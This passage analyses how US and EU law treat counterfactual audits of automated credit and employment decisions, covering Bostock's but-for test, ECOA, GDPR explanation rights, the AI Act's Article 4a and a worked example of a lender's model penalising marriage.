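US employment law also uses counterfactuals. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to fire people "because of" their sex, and in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) the Supreme Court held that this protects gay and transgender employees. Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion applied a but-for test, in which judges "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". In his example, an employer has two employees who are attracted to men and are alike in every relevant way, except that one is a man and the other a woman. If the employer fires only the man for this attraction, it would have kept him had he been a woman, so his sex is a but-for cause of the firing, though it need not be the only cause.

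An input flip follows the same steps, but it is ambiguous in Weinberger's example of the man fired for being married to a man. The comparison depends on how the file records the partner. If the file records the partner's sex, flipping the man's sex produces a woman with a male partner and reveals sex discrimination. If the file has a column that reads "same-sex partner: yes", the flip produces a woman with a female partner. The employer would fire her too, so the flip doesn't reveal the discrimination.

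Justice Samuel Alito raised a similar problem in his dissent, objecting that Gorsuch had compared a gay man with a straight woman, which changes sexual orientation as well as sex. Gorsuch replied that an employer can't identify someone as gay without taking that person's sex into account. On this reasoning, an auditor should recompute the "same-sex partner" column whenever sex changes, because its value depends on the employee's own sex. The audit's result would then match *Bostock*, but only because the auditor had adopted the majority's view of what to hold fixed.

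Robin Dembroff and Issa Kohler-Hausmann object to the but-for test used in *Bostock*, though not to the result. In *Supreme Confusion about Causality at the Supreme Court* (2022), they argue that the instruction to change someone's sex is ambiguous, and that the Court overlooked this because it misunderstood what sex and race are. As in Kohler-Hausmann's other work, they treat social expectations as part of the category itself, in this case the expectation that men will be attracted to women. They also think but-for reasoning tends to narrow the law's reach.

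Chastity Jones, a Black woman, lost a job offer because she wouldn't cut off her dreadlocks. In 2016, a federal appeals court rejected her claim of race discrimination, reasoning that people can change their hairstyle. An input flip that made her white but kept the dreadlocks would also have shown no discrimination, since the employer's policy applied to everyone. But if the employer disliked dreadlocks because it associated them with Black people, the flip would have left unchanged the trait the employer was reacting to.

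Title VII also covers some cases where changing a person's sex or race in the model's input wouldn't change the decision. Since 1991, an employee can win by showing that sex or race was a "motivating factor", even if other factors would have led to the same decision. The employer can then limit the remedies by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. So if a model rejects a woman and would still reject her if her sex were changed to male, that doesn't show that the employer ignored her sex.

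Title VII doesn't protect marital status, although many state laws do. An employer that hires married men but refuses married women still violates Title VII, because it treats the two sexes differently.

### Why a changed race is evidence and not proof

Suppose an audit finds that a lender's model would have approved a Black applicant if her file had said "white". A court would still need to know whether the auditor tested the version of the model the lender used, and whether the model made the decision, since an employee might have reviewed the file and refused the loan for another reason. If the counterfactual changed other features too, those changes might have been enough for approval without the change of race.

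The use of race might also have been lawful. ECOA allows "special purpose credit programs", which can reserve loans for people whom ordinary lending fails to serve. Until July 2026, a for-profit lender could limit such a program to members of one racial group. The new rule forbids for-profit lenders, but not nonprofits, to use race, color, national origin or sex in this way, so such a program is now much less likely to explain the use of race.

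If none of these doubts applies, an input flip is very strong evidence against a lender, because a credit-scoring system may not use race as a variable. A causal counterfactual is weaker in court, because a judge would also have to accept the auditor's theory of how race affected the applicant's income or education. Even then, under the CFPB's new rule, an effect through such features doesn't violate ECOA unless the lender intended it. The flip only tests how the model responds to a file, so philosophical doubts about whether the applicant could have been of another race matter less to it.

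### The EU's right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. When a company makes such a decision for the purposes of a contract or with the person's consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. People also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score is itself such a decision when another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer a contract.

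In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU explained what the right to information requires. A mobile operator had refused an Austrian woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the information it sent suggested that her credit was very good. A court-appointed expert thought the company should disclose the data behind the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex, along with the formula and the value it had assigned to her for each factor.

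The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough. The CJEU added that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Wachter and colleagues had proposed essentially this kind of explanation for European data-protection law eight years earlier.

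The Court offered this as one possibility and didn't specify which data a company has to vary. A lender might vary only income and debt and hold sex fixed. But the Court held that the main purpose of the information is to let people contest the decision, and an explanation that hid the influence of sex would defeat that purpose. The words "actually applied" should also rule out a counterfactual with needless changes, because it would misstate what affected the result.

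Companies can't refuse an explanation merely by claiming a trade secret. They must give the protected information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

### Sensitive data in the EU

The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and marital status aren't on the list. A European lender that wants to compare its treatment of men and women, or of married and single people, needs only an ordinary legal ground for using the data. To do the same for race, it also needs one of the GDPR's special exceptions. But in 2022 the Court of Justice held that a spouse's name can reveal sexual orientation, so a record of whom someone married may be special-category data even though being married isn't.

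| | Race | Sex | Marital status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected by ECOA (US credit) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protected by Title VII (US employment) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protected by the Fair Housing Act (US home loans) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Special-category data under the GDPR | Yes | No | No |

Automated decisions may not rely on special-category data unless the person explicitly consents or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026, goes further for consumer loans by excluding such data from creditworthiness assessments. It also gives consumers the right to a clear explanation of an automated assessment and to human review.

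The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes an exception for audits. It originally let providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that score people's credit or select job applicants, use special-category data to detect and correct bias. A lender that had bought its model from another company was a "deployer" and had no such permission. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the permission to deployers, and to the providers and deployers of other AI systems. The reasons given in the regulation are that deployers' actions can also cause bias and that detecting bias serves a substantial public interest.

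The permission, now in Article 4a, applies only when using the data is strictly necessary. Under the first condition in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, the company must be unable to detect and correct bias effectively with other data, including synthetic data. Counterfactual tests may not meet this condition, because an auditor can often run them by changing an input, such as race, for invented people. Comparing real applicants' outcomes by race is more likely to require their data. Companies must also restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The article doesn't require companies to carry out these audits.

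The Omnibus also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the deadlines moved to 2027 and 2028, with credit scoring due on December 2, 2027. The permission to use sensitive data already applies, so that providers can prepare.

It is less clear when people can rely on the Act's own right to an explanation, in Article 86. This right entitles them to learn what role a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affected them, and the main elements of that decision. It fills gaps left by other EU law, such as decisions that fall outside the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions because a person took part. Article 86 is in the part of the Act on remedies, not among the duties for high-risk systems, but it applies only to systems classified as high-risk. It is therefore doubtful whether anyone can rely on it before December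 2027.

### A lender finds "had the applicant been unmarried"

Suppose a US lender refuses a married woman an unsecured loan, and its internal audit returns the counterfactual "had the applicant been unmarried, the model would have approved her". The counterfactual changes nothing else in her file, so the model relied on her marital status. The lender can't say it was checking a spouse's rights in her collateral, because there is no collateral.

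The duty to give reasons might not force a lender to tell an applicant that she would have passed if she were unmarried. Suppose the pass mark is 600 and she scored 597. Compared with the average applicant, she lost 40 points for a short credit history, 30 for debt, 20 for recent applications, 15 for a new job and 5 for being married. If the lender reported the four largest shortfalls, it would leave out her marriage, even though she would have scored 602 and passed without that penalty. If the penalty had been 25 points, marriage would have been the third-largest shortfall, and the lender would have had to list an unlawful reason in its letter.

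The lender can't lawfully let the refusal stand, whatever the letter contains. It should remove marital status from the model, score her again and approve the loan. Under ECOA, a court setting punitive damages considers how intentional the violation was, so a lender that reads the audit and does nothing exposes itself to higher damages.

The lender may be able to keep the audit confidential. ECOA bars applicants and government agencies from using the results of a lender's self-test in discrimination cases, but only if the lender corrects any likely violation, which includes compensating or otherwise helping applicants whom the test identifies as probably wronged. The test must also create information that the lender couldn't have obtained from its existing records. Sending in pairs of testers who pose as applicants clearly qualifies, while analyzing old loan files does not. It is less clear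 whether running the model on an altered copy of her file qualifies, since the output is new but nearly all of the input was already in the records. Even if the privilege applies, her lawyer could still ask for her original file, which it doesn't cover.

The law is less settled if the model never received her marital status and the audit inferred it from a joint account. She would then be complaining about a proxy, and the regulation now requires intent. The lender didn't intend the effect when it trained the model, but it would know about the effect if it kept using the account after the audit. In a 1979 case about a hiring preference for veterans, the Supreme Court held that intentional sex discrimination means acting because of a harmful effect on women, not merely in spite of it. A court that applied this test to ECOA would probably side with the lender.

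A European lender that relied on the model alone would have to give her a fuller explanation if she asked, including how it had actually used her data. If the marriage penalty decided the result, an explanation that omitted it would be hard to defend. The lender could withhold the full formula and the findings about other applicants unless an authority or court ordered otherwise. The GDPR has no privilege for self-tests, so she might also demand the audit's finding about her own file. The Court of Justice has held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data but that the legal analysis in an immigration file is not personal data, and an audit finding resembles both.

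Even with that explanation, she might not have a clear claim. EU law plainly forbids a lender from penalizing married women while sparing married men, because that is sex discrimination. If the model penalizes both equally, she would have to show that the penalty puts women at a particular disadvantage, rely on her country's own law, or argue that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights covers marital status even though its open-ended list of grounds doesn't name it.
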